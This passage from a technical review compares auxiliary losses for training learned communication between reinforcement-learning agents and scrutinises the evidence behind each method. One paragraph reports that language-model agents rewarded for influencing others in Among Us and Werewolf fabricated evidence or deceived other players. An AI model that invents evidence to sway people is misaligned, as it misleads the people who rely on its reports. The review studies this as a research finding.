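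The evidence about what those messages contained is weaker. Symbols and receivers' actions were strongly related only in the less than 10% of steps where influence was above its mean. This finding is partly circular, because those steps were selected for messages having changed actions. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more reward (correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). This is consistent with the messages being useful but does not prove that influence caused the higher reward.

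It is not clear why the reward worked in one set of games and not the other. Jaques and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction keeps senders reliable, because a sender with worthless messages loses its influence over time. But Treasure Hunt also involves hundreds of repeated messages, so repetition alone is not enough.

### Influence in a useful direction

More recent methods reward influence only when it leads somewhere good. Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, train a sender to predict how its environment will change and to pass a vector to a receiver that acts. Their causal-influence loss is

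−E[ U × KL( π(· | o, 0) ‖ π(· | o, m) ) ],

where o is the current observation, m the message and 0 a vector of zeros. The weight U is high when the receiver's action turned out better than expected or when the message raised the receiver's own estimate of future reward. It is never negative, so harmful influence earns nothing.

Martinez and colleagues then froze the sender and paired it with untrained receivers in unfamiliar grid worlds, with 30 random seeds per setting. Receivers whose sender had trained without the influence loss needed almost twice as many interactions to match the full method. They also earned less final reward in two of the tasks, one with lava and one with moving obstacles. The ablation removes the influence term and its weight together, so it does not show which of them matters.

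A control with random messages shows a limit of influence as a measure. These messages shifted the receiver's action probabilities a great deal, in several environments more than the trained sender's did, but receivers trained with them did not solve the harder tasks consistently. Part of the measured shift may come from using zeros in place of a message as the comparison, because Martinez and colleagues, unlike Eccles and colleagues, do not train a separate copy of the policy for that input. The setup used by Martinez and colleagues also provides little evidence about sharing private information, because sender and receiver get the same observation at every step. The sender's advantage is a short memory and what it has learned about the environment.

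*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains language-model agents to play a version of *Among Us*, in which a group must identify a hidden impostor. A listening loss trains each agent to name the impostor after every message. The sender also receives a speaking reward for influencing the others toward the correct answer, measured by how much their belief in it rises. Agents trained with the full method won about twice as often as those trained with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the gain came with the listening loss rather than the speaking reward.

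The agents often accused the right player using evidence they had made up. The speaking reward depends on what the others come to believe about the impostor, and a false observation can raise that belief just as a true one can. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards influence in the game Werewolf even when it is openly deceptive. An agent on the wolves' side earns the reward when good players start to suspect each other.

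### Signalling losses for continuous messages and for actions

The signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues needs a probability for every symbol, so it does not carry over directly to messages made of real numbers. Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, replace the overall entropy with a penalty on messages that lie close together. Each component of a message lies between −1 and 1, with the two ends joined to form a circle. For every pair of messages in a batch, the penalty is

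max(λ₂ − λ₁d, 0),

where d is the distance between them. Messages closer than λ₂/λ₁ push each other apart, and more distant pairs have no effect. There is no target for conditional entropy, because the sender's policy controls its own randomness.

They tested the idea in a guessing game. The sender knows a sequence of three letters from a three-letter alphabet, and after each guess it sends the receiver a message. The team earns more for correct letters and for finishing quickly. The table gives the score of the best batch in each run, averaged over 30 runs, where 1 is optimal.

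| What trains the messages | Discrete messages | Continuous messages | Continuous, with gradients between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.693 | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| Signalling loss only | 0.551 | 0.803 | 0.958 |
| Both | 0.782 | 0.897 | 0.921 |

The first two columns test Eccles and colleagues' caveat, because there a sender trained only on the signalling loss gets no information about reward. With discrete messages, the signalling loss alone did clearly worse than reward alone. The sender also sees the latest guess and the turn number, so it can reduce the loss partly by reporting things the receiver already knows. With continuous messages, the signalling loss alone did about as well as reward alone, and the combination did best. In the last column, the receiver's learning also shapes the messages through the channel, so reward affects them even under "signalling loss only". Villanger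 and Bojesen suggest that the extra reward term mostly adds noise in that case, because a single message can hold everything the receiver needs.

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* narrows the signalling loss to one subject, the senders' own actions. During training, a prediction network q guesses the actions a from the messages m. Its accuracy gives a lower bound on their mutual information:

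I(A; M) ≥ E[log q(a | m)] + H(A).

The two sides differ by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of actions given messages and the network's predicted distribution. This divergence is never negative, and better predictions reduce it, which raises the bound. The gradient flows back into the message encoder.

This is essentially speaker consistency, so a high value is not evidence of listening. But the encoder in this system also learns from the receivers' gradients, so the loss does not have to produce useful messages by itself.

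The ablations covered a grid world, StarCraft battles and simulated football, with four to six random seeds each. Removing the prediction network slowed learning or lowered the win rate, depending on the tasks. Removing both the network and the mask that filters out unimportant messages clearly lowered the win rate in every set of tasks. A loss weight of 0.1 worked in most tasks, but in one set of grid worlds a weight of 0.5 combined with a strict mask made performance collapse.

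## Messages trained to reconstruct what the sender sees

A sender can satisfy the signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues by reporting anything in its history. Other losses specify what the message should contain. They train the sender together with a second network that predicts some target from the message, so the message has to contain the information needed for that prediction.

Hausknecht and Stone, in *Grounded Semantic Networks for Learning Shared Communication Protocols*, took this approach in 2016 with the receiver's immediate reward as the target. The loss of their Grounded Semantic Network is

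E[ (r₂ − R(M(o₁), a₂))² ],

where M turns the sender's observation o₁ into a message, and R predicts the receiver's reward r₂ from that message and the receiver's action a₂. In the room with four quadrants, the reward depends on the goal and on where the receiver goes, so this loss favours messages about the goal over messages about the wall colour. Training requires the receiver's actions and rewards and is therefore centralised. The trained sender needs only its own observation.

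Hausknecht and Stone tested the Grounded Semantic Network in simulated soccer, where a blind player had to reach the ball. A teammate that could see the ball but not walk sent the blind player four real numbers per step. Only the Grounded Semantic Network solved the task. RIAL and a method with DIAL-style gradients between agents both failed, and disabling the messages did not change how their blind players behaved. Without messages, the Grounded Semantic Network's blind player walked straight ahead wherever the ball was. That player had no other information about the ball, so its success with messages is good evidence that it used them.

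Hausknecht and Stone think the gradients between agents pushed messages towards whatever indicated a high reward for the receiver, such as "the ball is straight ahead", whether or not it was true. This tendency helped in a second game, where each agent's reward rose as its partner's message got closer to the agent's own secret number. Only the method with gradients between agents succeeded in that game. The Grounded Semantic Network failed because it learns to predict the receiver's reward, not to increase it.

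### Ten bits from an autoencoder

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) takes its target from the sender's own observation, which makes independent training possible. Each agent sees part of the environment as an image. A convolutional image encoder turns the image o into a vector of 128 features, φ(o). A small network compresses these features into a message m of ten bits, and a decoder tries to recover the features from the message. The auxiliary loss is the reconstruction error

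‖φ(o) − φ̂(m)‖²,

where φ̂(m) is the decoder's output.

Rounding the message to bits would normally block learning, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Lin and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which rounds the values in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if no rounding had happened.

Each agent also receives messages. It feeds the messages from the previous step and its own image features into a recurrent policy, which learns from task reward. The agents share no weights, and no gradients pass between them, so they may develop different codes, and each agent has to learn to interpret every other agent's messages. A message depends only on the sender's current image, so an agent that has turned away from the goal can no longer report it, and the receiver has to remember any earlier report.

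The agents trained on three tasks:

- In the CIFAR game, each of two agents sees a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. After five steps of messages, each must name the class of the other's photograph. A correct answer adds 0.5 to the reward, so the reward roughly equals the share of correct answers, and guessing earns about 0.1.
- In RedBlueDoors, two agents on a 10×10 grid see only the 3×3 squares around them. Both earn 1 if a red door opens before a blue one. If the blue door opens first, the episode ends with no reward. The agents can divide the work, but one agent could also open both doors.
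- In FindGoal, three agents with a 7×7 view search a 15×15 grid with 25 obstacles. Each earns 1 for reaching the goal and another 1 when all three have arrived. They can manage this without messages, so the measure is how many steps they take.

The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals over ten random seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed.

| Messages | CIFAR game: reward | RedBlueDoors: reward | FindGoal: steps |
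|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 ± 0.009 | 0.123 ± 0.096 | 169.0 ± 26.8 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 ± 0.013 | 0.174 ± 0.009 | 184.8 ± 25.2 |
| Learned from reward, with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 ± 0.019 | 0.729 ± 0.072 | 158.0 ± 12.3 |
| Autoencoded | 0.348 ± 0.041 | 0.984 ± 0.002 | 103.5 ± 20.2 |
| Policy network's state, reduced to the same size | 0.107 ± 0.021 | 0.382 ± 0.022 | 188.3 ± 33.6 |
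| Policy network's last hidden layer, sent in full | 0.346 ± 0.070 | 0.912 ± 0.046 | 111.1 ± 26.1 |

Autoencoded messages did best in every column. Messages learned from reward alone were hardly better than no messages. In FindGoal, agents using them took slightly longer on average than agents without a channel, although the intervals overlap. The signalling and listening losses helped little outside RedBlueDoors.

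The last two rows, which come from the appendix, qualify the result. Agents that sent the full hidden layer as real numbers did nearly as well as the autoencoded teams without a reconstruction loss, so the autoencoder's advantage is clearest when the channel is narrow. Two other ways of fitting the hidden layer into the same small message reached at most 0.739 in RedBlueDoors, and one of them slowed FindGoal to 228.6 steps.

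### Adding reward to the autoencoder

Autoencoding does not take the task into account, but adding a message policy trained on reward did not improve results in Lin and colleagues' experiments. They kept the autoencoder and added a recurrent policy that chose the message symbols based on its representation. Teams with this policy did worse than teams with the autoencoder alone in the CIFAR game and RedBlueDoors, and about the same in FindGoal. Training for up to a million iterations did not help, nor did alternating between the two objectives, with one part frozen while the other trained.

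Lin and colleagues hypothesise that what a sender sees is poorly correlated with the reward its message leads to. If so, the message policy gets noisy gradients that may conflict with those for the action policy, and sender and receiver again have to explore together. With autoencoding alone, only the receiver has to explore, and the sender's code stabilises as the reconstruction error falls. Hausknecht and Stone, also concerned about stability, trained their message network at a tenth of the policies' learning rate so that agents could adapt to changes in the code.

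Another possible reason is that the reconstruction loss grounds the representation that the new policy builds on, but not the symbols the policy sends. The policy can turn informative features into meaningless symbols, so a babbling equilibrium is possible again. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when reward and reconstruction both train the same message layer.

Lo, Foerster and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), where they let the receivers' reward gradients flow back into the layer that produces autoencoded messages, as in DIAL. This generally lowered performance, and did not improve it in FindGoal. But reward does not always interfere with an auxiliary loss. It did not in Villanger and Bojesen's guessing game, where the agents exchanged no gradients.

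### Whether the messages caused the improvement

To test whether the messages were meaningful, Lin and colleagues also collected about 4,096 of them from RedBlueDoors, projected them onto a plane and grouped nearby points. One cluster occurred when no door was visible and another when the red door was open. This is evidence only of positive signalling, which the loss trains for directly, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. It does not show that receivers used the messages.

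For the other piece of evidence, Lin and colleagues measured the entropy of the receivers' action probabilities. In RedBlueDoors, entropy fell sharply for the agent at the blue door once its partner had opened the red one. In FindGoal, it fell for the last agent to arrive once the first had reached the goal. Agents trained without autoencoding showed no such drop.

The RedBlueDoors result is more persuasive because the doors are on opposite sides of the grid and the waiting agent can see only one square in each direction. In FindGoal, the last agent may already be getting close to the goal by the time the first arrives. In both cases, the drop coincides with an event, but Lin and colleagues did not change the messages to see whether the drop would disappear. For example, they could have replayed messages from before the red door opened and checked whether the partner still went to the blue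 door.

The main comparison also lacks a condition that keeps the reconstruction loss but silences the channel. The sender and receiver parts of each agent share an image encoder. Lin and colleagues optimise the two losses jointly and describe nothing that would stop the reconstruction gradient from reaching that encoder. The reconstruction loss might therefore improve an agent's vision and help it find doors and goals even if the agent never read a message.

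A reconstruction loss can greatly help a single agent that sends no messages. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, trained agents to control simulated robots from camera images. On a walking task, an image-based agent without an auxiliary loss scored 33, while an agent given the body's positions and velocities directly scored 974. With an image-reconstruction loss and some changes to stabilize training, image-based agents matched the best methods that learn a model of their environment, one of which had scored 949 on the same task.

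This benefit may not carry over in full, because Lin and colleagues reconstruct the features themselves, whereas Yarats and colleagues reconstruct pixels, which forces the features to retain the image. An encoder that produced the same features for every image would make Lin and colleagues' loss zero, and only the reward gradient works against this. The loss could therefore improve an agent's vision, leave it unchanged or make it worse. A silent-channel control would show which of these happens in RedBlueDoors, where agents without messages scored 0.123 on a task that one competent agent could complete alone.

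This objection does not apply to the CIFAR game, because an agent's own photograph contains no information about its partner's, so better vision alone cannot raise its score above chance. The rise from 0.099 to 0.348 must have come through the messages. For FindGoal, Lo and colleagues provide indirect support. They describe a version in which the reconstruction loss trains only the message layer and so cannot improve the features behind the agent's actions. Autoencoded messages still shortened the search compared with having no channel.

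A score of 0.348 also means that about two thirds of the answers were wrong, although ten bits are more than enough to name one of ten classes. The channel's width was probably not the problem, since sending the full hidden layer scored no better. More likely, the encoder discarded the class, and reconstructing the features cannot restore it. An agent is rewarded for naming the class of its partner's photograph, so its reward does not train its encoder to retain the class of its own. But the receivers may also have failed to learn from messages that did contain the class, and the reported results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

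Lin and colleagues state two main limits. All their agents have the same architecture and autoencoding loss, whereas real teams may be mixed. The agents also communicate their observations indiscriminately, which could fail when they need to be selective. In the room with four quadrants, if the goal and the wall colour are equally prominent in the sender's features, the reconstruction loss does not favour reporting the goal over the colour. Chauhan and Bera's best-reconstructing code had the same problem.

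### Representations fixed before training

Some later methods train the sender's representation by prediction. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) use centralised training with a loss that trains messages to help predict the agents' next observations. In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) separate the message further from the task. They first train an image encoder, then freeze it and copy it to every robot. The robots broadcast the encoder's output, and only the receiver learns from reward.

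Wang and colleagues' encoder compresses a camera image into 64 numbers, called a latent. It trains on 204,800 images from random movement. A predictor learns to produce the next image's latent from the current image's latent and the robot's action. Extra loss terms prevent the encoder from giving every image the same latent. Alongside the prediction loss, they kept an auxiliary reconstruction loss, which they had found necessary in a grid-world version of the task.

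The test uses two robots in an arena divided by a barrier with two corridors. A hazard blocks one corridor at random. One robot, the scout, stays still and can see which corridor is blocked. The other, the navigator, must cross the barrier but cannot see the hazard from where it has to choose a corridor. Every message also includes the scout's position relative to the navigator. All conditions use the same delay, receiver and training budget, and the same message size except when the scout sends a raw image. The table shows how often the navigator chose the clear corridor at the end of training in the camera-based simulation.

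| What the scout sends | Numbers per message | Training runs | Clear corridor chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent of its current image | 66 | 5 | 0.997 |
| The blocked corridor, as a hand-designed bit | 66 | 5 | 0.988 |
| Raw image | 12,290 | 3 | 0.819 |
| Its own position | 66 | 3 | 0.484 |
| Its own trajectory | 66 | 3 | 0.477 |
| Nothing beyond the relative position | 66 | 5 | 0.496 |

The latent did as well as the hand-designed bit. The comparison with position messages is less informative than it looks, because the scout never moves, so its position cannot depend on the hazard. Wang and colleagues note this and suggest a moving scout for a fairer test. The raw image did worse on average than the latent because one of its three runs stayed at chance, while the other two finished near 0.95. The difference between the raw image and the latent is not statistically significant.

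This setup largely avoids the gap in Lin and colleagues' comparison. The encoder is frozen, and the network that chooses the corridor receives only the message, so improvements in the navigator's own vision cannot explain the result. When Wang and colleagues gave trained navigators real messages from other episodes, their choices fell to chance (0.492), as they had to because the network has no other input. The grid world is a stronger test of whether receivers rely on messages, because its navigator also has its own view. Corrupting the messages there ruined 10 of the 12 successful policies. The other two had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if it was blocked.

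Wang and colleagues used the hand-designed bit to separate failures of representation from failures of optimisation. If a team fails even with a perfect message, the encoder did not cause the failure. This happened when they first let the navigator control its velocity directly. Six training configurations failed, so they replaced the latent with the bit. Two runs with the bit chose the clear corridor 44% and 53% of the time, compared with 51% without a message.

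The cause was inadequate exploration. To reach the other corridor, the navigator had to move 1.25 metres sideways in about 30 steps, at no more than 0.05 metres per step, so its sideways commands had to average 0.83 of the maximum. Random exploration with a standard deviation of 0.6 per step mostly cancels out over 30 steps, and its average has a standard deviation of only 0.11. The required average is 7.6 standard deviations away, with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴. The navigator never tried the other corridor, so it could not learn that the message should determine its choice. Wang and colleagues solved the problem by having the navigator pick a corridor once per episode and using a controller they had trained beforehand to do the driving. All the results in the table use this arrangement.

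The failed navigators also show that a receiver can respond strongly to a message without using it for the decision that matters. Flipping the bit shifted one navigator's average sideways command by 2.69 standard deviations and cut its success rate from 1.00 to 0.41, but the navigator entered the same corridor every time. A measure such as CIC would have shown a large influence.

It would also have been useful to give receivers in the CIFAR game a perfect message, the true class. This would have shown whether they scored only about 0.35 because of the autoencoded messages or because they couldn't use even a perfect message well.

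Wang and colleagues conclude that a frozen latent is sufficient for a receiver to learn from reward, not that it is necessary. The encoder's task is easy because the scout watches one fixed scene with two possible hazard positions, so the receiver only has to tell two kinds of latent apart. An untrained encoder might also produce distinguishable latents, but the comparison does not include one. Wang and colleagues also checked before freezing the encoder that a probe could read the hazard from its output, so they already knew that the latents contained the relevant information.

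In a test with a physical robot's camera, a retrained encoder and a probe fitted to real images identified the hazard correctly in all 102 live decisions. The robot did not drive itself during this test, and a simple rule based on the share of red pixels also made no errors.

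## Messages trained to agree across agents

Agents trained with autoencoding can end up using different codes from their teammates. Lo and colleagues instead train agents to send similar messages when the environment is in a similar state, a method they call Communication Alignment Contrastive Learning (CACL). Contrastive learning, which comes from computer vision, trains a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph, and different outputs for views of different things. In CACL, the views are the agents' observations. For example, two agents in different corners of a grid see different parts of the same state.

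### The contrastive loss

Lo and colleagues use closeness in time as a stand-in for similarity between states. For a message m, the positives are all the other messages that any agent, including the sender itself, sent within w steps of m in the same episode. The loss for m is

−(1/|H|) Σₕ log [ exp(m·h/η) / Σₖ exp(m·k/η) ],

where h runs over the set H of positives and k runs over every other message in the batch, positives included. The total loss adds this up over messages.

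Messages are vectors of real numbers, scaled to length 1 before the calculation. The dot product m·h is then the cosine of the angle between two messages, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The fraction is close to 1 when h is much more similar to m than the rest of the batch is, so increasing it makes m more similar to h and less similar to the other messages. Dividing by |H| gives each positive equal weight. The temperature η, which Lo and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar messages.

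For example, suppose a batch holds four two-dimensional messages, one from each of two agents in each of two episodes.

| Message | Episode | Vector | Similarity to its positive | Highest similarity to the other episode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 (b) | 0.60 (d) | 0.13 |
| b | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 (a) | 0.96 (d) | 1.81 |
| c | 2 | (0, 1) | 0.80 (d) | 0.60 (b) | 0.13 |
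| d | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 (c) | 0.96 (b) | 1.81 |

Message b has similarities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96 to a, c and d. Dividing by the temperature of 0.1 gives 8, 6 and 9.6, so b's loss is −log [e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶ + e⁹·⁶)] = 1.81. The loss is high because b is closer to d, from the other episode, than to a. Training turns b towards a and away from d. If b moved to (1, 0) and d to (0, 1), each of the four losses would fall to about 0.0001. At the low temperature, d accounts for 81% of the denominator in b's loss, compared with 39% at a temperature of 1.

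The agents train independently. Each computes this loss from the messages it has sent and received, and adds it to its reinforcement-learning loss with a weight of 0.5. The contrastive loss trains only the message layer, which reward does not train, so a gain cannot come from the loss improving how agents encode their observations. The message layer takes the encoding of the current observation as input. Lo and colleagues also tried feeding it the recurrent memory, but learning was less stable.

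### Three tasks

Lo and colleagues compared CACL with DIAL, autoencoded messages, the listening loss of Eccles and colleagues, and agents that had no channel. Each message was four numbers between 0 and 1, and they ran each method with six random seeds. CACL performed best in all three tasks, by margins that varied widely.

The smallest gain came in Traffic Junction, where five cars that see only a very short distance cross a 7×7 grid and can only accelerate or brake. Agents without messages already avoided most collisions there. The largest gain came in Find-Goal, a harder version of the FindGoal search in which each of three agents sees 3×3 squares instead of 7×7. Agents without messages did worst in this task, which is consistent with the short view making a teammate's report more valuable.

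In Predator-Prey, four predators that cannot see each other must block two randomly moving prey on all sides on a 7×7 grid. CACL teams caught both prey in 66.67% of final test episodes, compared with 51.67% for autoencoded messages, 48.33% for no messages and 33.34% for DIAL. Lo and colleagues call CACL "significantly better", but these figures come from ten episodes per seed. The lead over autoencoding is 40 episodes against 31 out of 60, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level even if all the episodes are treated as independent. CACL teams caught no prey about as often as teams without messages (33.33% against 36.67%), but whenever they caught one prey, they also caught the other.

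In this task, CACL did poorly when only messages from the same step counted as positives, and using a single positive per message cut the average reward to 1.36, with a standard deviation of 9.46.

When Lo and colleagues added DIAL's gradients to the contrastive loss, performance fell in Traffic Junction and Predator-Prey and changed little in Find-Goal, much as it had with autoencoding. They suggest that DIAL's noisy gradients conflict with the contrastive ones, leaving messages that serve neither purpose well. They also suggest that the contrastive messages may already have contained what the receivers needed, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

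### Whether the agents share a code

Lo and colleagues attribute CACL's success to a more consistent communication protocol. To measure consistency, they feed one agent's observations to its teammates and compute the cosine similarity between that agent's message and the teammates' messages. Protocol symmetry is the average of this similarity over agents and time steps.

| Messages | Predator-Prey | Find-Goal | Traffic Junction |
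|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Listening loss | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoded | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| CACL | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Even unrelated messages have an average cosine similarity above 0, because the numbers in a message are never negative. Two independent messages with four numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have an average similarity of about 0.78, and two made of random zeros and ones average about 0.5. The 0.80 for autoencoded messages in Traffic Junction could reflect very little agreement. CACL's scores are well above both baselines, but a team whose members always sent the same constant vector would score 1. It would help to also report the similarity between messages about different observations.

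A shared code also does not by itself improve teamwork. CACL's symmetry was highest in Traffic Junction, where messages helped least. Lo and colleagues report only a "possible correlation" between symmetry and performance.

### Reading the goal's location from messages

To find out what the Find-Goal messages contained, Lo and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on them. The first predicted whether the sender could see the goal. The second used only messages from senders that could see the goal, and predicted which of five regions of the grid the goal was in. They balanced the classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time for the first probe and 20% for the second. The main results are for probes with two layers, like the network agents use to read each other's messages. In the appendix, they repeat the test with a single linear layer.

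| Messages | Goal visible, two layers | Goal visible, one layer | Goal's region, two layers | Goal's region, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 99.45% | 94.21% | 68.15% | 52.29% |
| Listening loss | 98.87% | 96.93% | 78.31% | 53.65% |
| Autoencoded | 99.75% | 96.27% | 76.14% | 48.16% |
| CACL | 97.75% | 87.65% | 91.28% | 79.18% |

CACL's messages were the most informative about the goal's region but the least informative about whether the sender could see the goal. Lo and colleagues conclude that aligning messages across agents leads to a more global understanding of location. The loss and the probe each give a reason to be cautious about this conclusion.

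#### A preference for whatever stays constant

In the example with four messages, the loss falls almost to zero once each episode has its own vector. It makes no difference whether the vector reflects the goal's position, the colour of a wall, the pattern of obstacles or anything else the agents can see that stays fixed during an episode and differs between episodes.

Experiments with images show how strong this preference can be. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained encoders by prediction on videos of a moving dot and probed them for the dot's position. These encoders did at least as well as encoders trained by reconstruction when the background noise changed at every step, but failed when it stayed fixed. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found the same failure with a second method and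 real videos of a pendulum. They traced it to taking the negatives, the examples to push away, from other episodes. Fixed noise separates episodes perfectly, so the encoder learns the noise. When they took the negatives from other moments of the same episode, the probe's error fell to about the level of supervised training.

A contrastive loss can also train an encoder to rely on a feature that changes. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, probed encoders trained on the game Boxing, whose screen shows a clock. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a contrastive method scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 to 0.19 for the boxers' coordinates. A network trained to predict pixels scored 0.27 for the clock and 0.42 to 0.54 for the coordinates.

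Lo and colleagues describe their negatives as coming from other episodes. Their formula also includes messages from the same episode outside the time window, but these are a small minority in a batch of many episodes. CACL should therefore share the preference for features that stay constant within an episode, and the probe results are consistent with this. The goal's region is the same for every agent throughout an episode, but whether an agent can see the goal changes as it moves and can differ between agents at the same moment. The loss pulls together messages that two agents send within a few steps of each other, even when one can see the goal and the other can't.

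This preference is probably an advantage in Find-Goal, because the receivers need the goal's position. Gulati and Nemenman's remedy would be counterproductive there, because negatives from the same episode share the goal's position, so the sender would have no incentive to report it. In Predator-Prey, by contrast, the prey and the predators both move. Lo and Sengupta (2022), in *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, nevertheless reported gains in that task with an earlier version that treated all the messages in an episode as positives. Its loss even more strongly favoured features that last a whole episode, so it is unclear which message content produced the gains.

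However, CACL's messages carried more than the identity of the episode. When Lo and colleagues grouped similar Find-Goal messages, one cluster came from senders that could see the goal and another from senders that could see a teammate. The clusters could include messages from different agents and episodes.

Matching messages across agents has a more basic limitation. It rewards the sender only for reporting what both agents' observations reveal, but the most useful message is about something the receiver cannot see. In the room with four quadrants, the receiver cannot see the goal, so its own messages cannot depend on the goal, and matching them does not reward the sender for reporting it. Matching the sender's own messages within the time window does reward reporting the goal, because the sender can see it throughout, but it also rewards reporting the wall colour for the same reason.

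#### A probe that may recognise episodes

Lo and colleagues collected the probe's messages from 30 episodes per method and divided the samples at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. They don't say whether they kept each episode's messages together. If they split individual messages, those from one episode would usually fall on both sides. The goal doesn't move during an episode, and an agent that waits beside it sends nearly the same message at every step. The probe could then score well by matching test messages to episodes in its training data. CACL would benefit most from this, because its loss makes messages from one episode similar. Anand and colleagues, whose probing work Lo and colleagues cite, made sure their training and test sets had no duplicates.

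The other methods' high scores add to the suspicion. A 3×3 view shows where the goal is relative to the agent, but seldom where the agent is on a 15×15 grid, and Lo and colleagues mention no coordinates among the inputs in this task. Even so, DIAL's messages identified the goal's region 68.15% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from views that include the edge of the grid, or from earlier messages. But the obstacles around the goal also differ between episodes, which would help a probe recognise the episode.

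Two results in the appendix suggest that recognising episodes is not the whole explanation. First, CACL's lead over autoencoded messages grew from 15 to 31 percentage points with a linear probe, which has only 25 adjustable numbers and so can memorise little. With only 30 episodes, though, even a small probe can fit some of them individually. Second, in a comparison that needs no split of the data, Lo and colleagues compared messages about a goal at [1, 1] with messages about goals further along the diagonal, at [5, 5], [9, 9] and [13, 13]. Similarity fell with distance under CACL but not under autoencoding. This is better evidence that the messages reflect location, although three values would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and both ends of the diagonal are close to the edge of the grid.

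The random split is therefore a reason to doubt the 91.28% figure, but it does not prove that the figure is inflated. Testing the probe on whole episodes that it had not trained on would show whether the figure falls, and by how much.

### Unfamiliar partners

CACL aligns only agents that train together. Lo and colleagues combined agents from different training runs and found that performance dropped severely for every method. In Find-Goal, mixed CACL teams took 468.75 steps on average, out of a maximum of 512. In Predator-Prey, where catching a prey earns 10, their average reward was −17.20. This was still the best result among mixed teams whose agents were all trained with the same method, ahead of −22.85 for DIAL and −37.86 for autoencoding.

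The loss allows such failures because it depends only on dot products between messages. Reordering the four numbers in every message in the same way changes no dot product, so each code has up to 24 equally good versions, and nothing leads separate runs to the same one. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the messages, because agents from different runs may also have learned incompatible ways of moving. Lo and colleagues did not mix agents trained without a channel, which would have shown how much this matters.

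### SCALE-COMM and its additional losses

Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, combine a contrastive loss like CACL's with four others, mainly for warehouse robots that choose which deliveries to make. An encoder turns each robot's observation into an internal vector, and a linear layer turns that into what they call a message. The losses, with their weights, are:

- The cross-agent contrast (1.0) pulls a robot's message towards the internal vectors of other robots in similar situations.
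- The predictive loss (0.8) trains the current message to pick out the same robot's internal vector a few steps later from a set of alternatives. It is meant to capture developments such as growing congestion.
- The nearest-neighbour contrast (0.5) compares each message with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder and with a store of past vectors, so that small changes in the observation do not move the message far.
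- The prototype loss (0.3) pulls messages towards a limited set of learned vectors, which should come to stand for recurring events such as a blocked aisle.
- The invariance loss (0.2) combines several consistency terms. One is a smoothness term that keeps messages from consecutive steps close together.

The encoder first learns from these losses alone, using data from a hand-written policy. Reinforcement learning then trains the robots' policy, with only a temporal loss alongside it.

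Abouelyazid and Hammad compared their method, SCALE-COMM, with CACL, autoencoding and versions of both that add DIAL's gradients, using five seeds. In Find-Goal, SCALE-COMM needed about 120 steps, compared with 175 for CACL and 215 for autoencoding. It also did best in Predator-Prey and Traffic Junction. Adding DIAL's gradients to CACL lowered the number of steps in Find-Goal from about 175 to 140, whereas Lo and colleagues had found no improvement. The harm from combining the two signals may therefore depend on the implementation.

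These results provide little evidence about communication, because Abouelyazid and Hammad write that SCALE-COMM "does not perform explicit runtime message passing between agents". The policy they describe takes in only the robot's own internal vector and a weighted summary of its own candidate deliveries, so no robot acts on a message from another. The losses may well improve how each robot represents its surroundings, as image reconstruction did for the single agents of Yarats and colleagues, but that is different from learning to communicate.

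The ablations measure only the representation. Removing the contrastive alignment cut the accuracy of retrieving the matching vector from 0.984 to 0.712. Removing the prototype loss cut a score for how well the prototypes matched real task categories from 0.873 to 0.392, and a linear probe's accuracy from 0.995 to 0.884. Abouelyazid and Hammad did not remove the predictive, nearest-neighbour or smoothness terms separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. The full method scored only 0.046 for consistency between adjacent time steps, compared with about 0.040 for simpler methods without those terms.

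In the warehouse, policies that started from SCALE-COMM's encoder made 37.20 deliveries per episode, compared with 35.10 to 35.30 for three standard image-learning methods. The gain was about 5%, or roughly one standard deviation, and runtime was 77% longer. Probe accuracy may reveal little about performance. Two of the standard methods, SimCLR and SwAV, had probe accuracies of 0.894 and 0.377, but their robots made almost the same number of deliveries, 35.30 and 35.20.

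## Messages from which receivers must rebuild the global state

Several methods train the receiver to rebuild the global state from its own observation and the messages it gets. Unlike autoencoding or a contrastive loss across agents, this loss depends on what the receiver is missing. In the room with four quadrants, a message about the goal lowers the loss because the receiver cannot see the goal. However, the loss needs the true state as its target, so training must be centralised.

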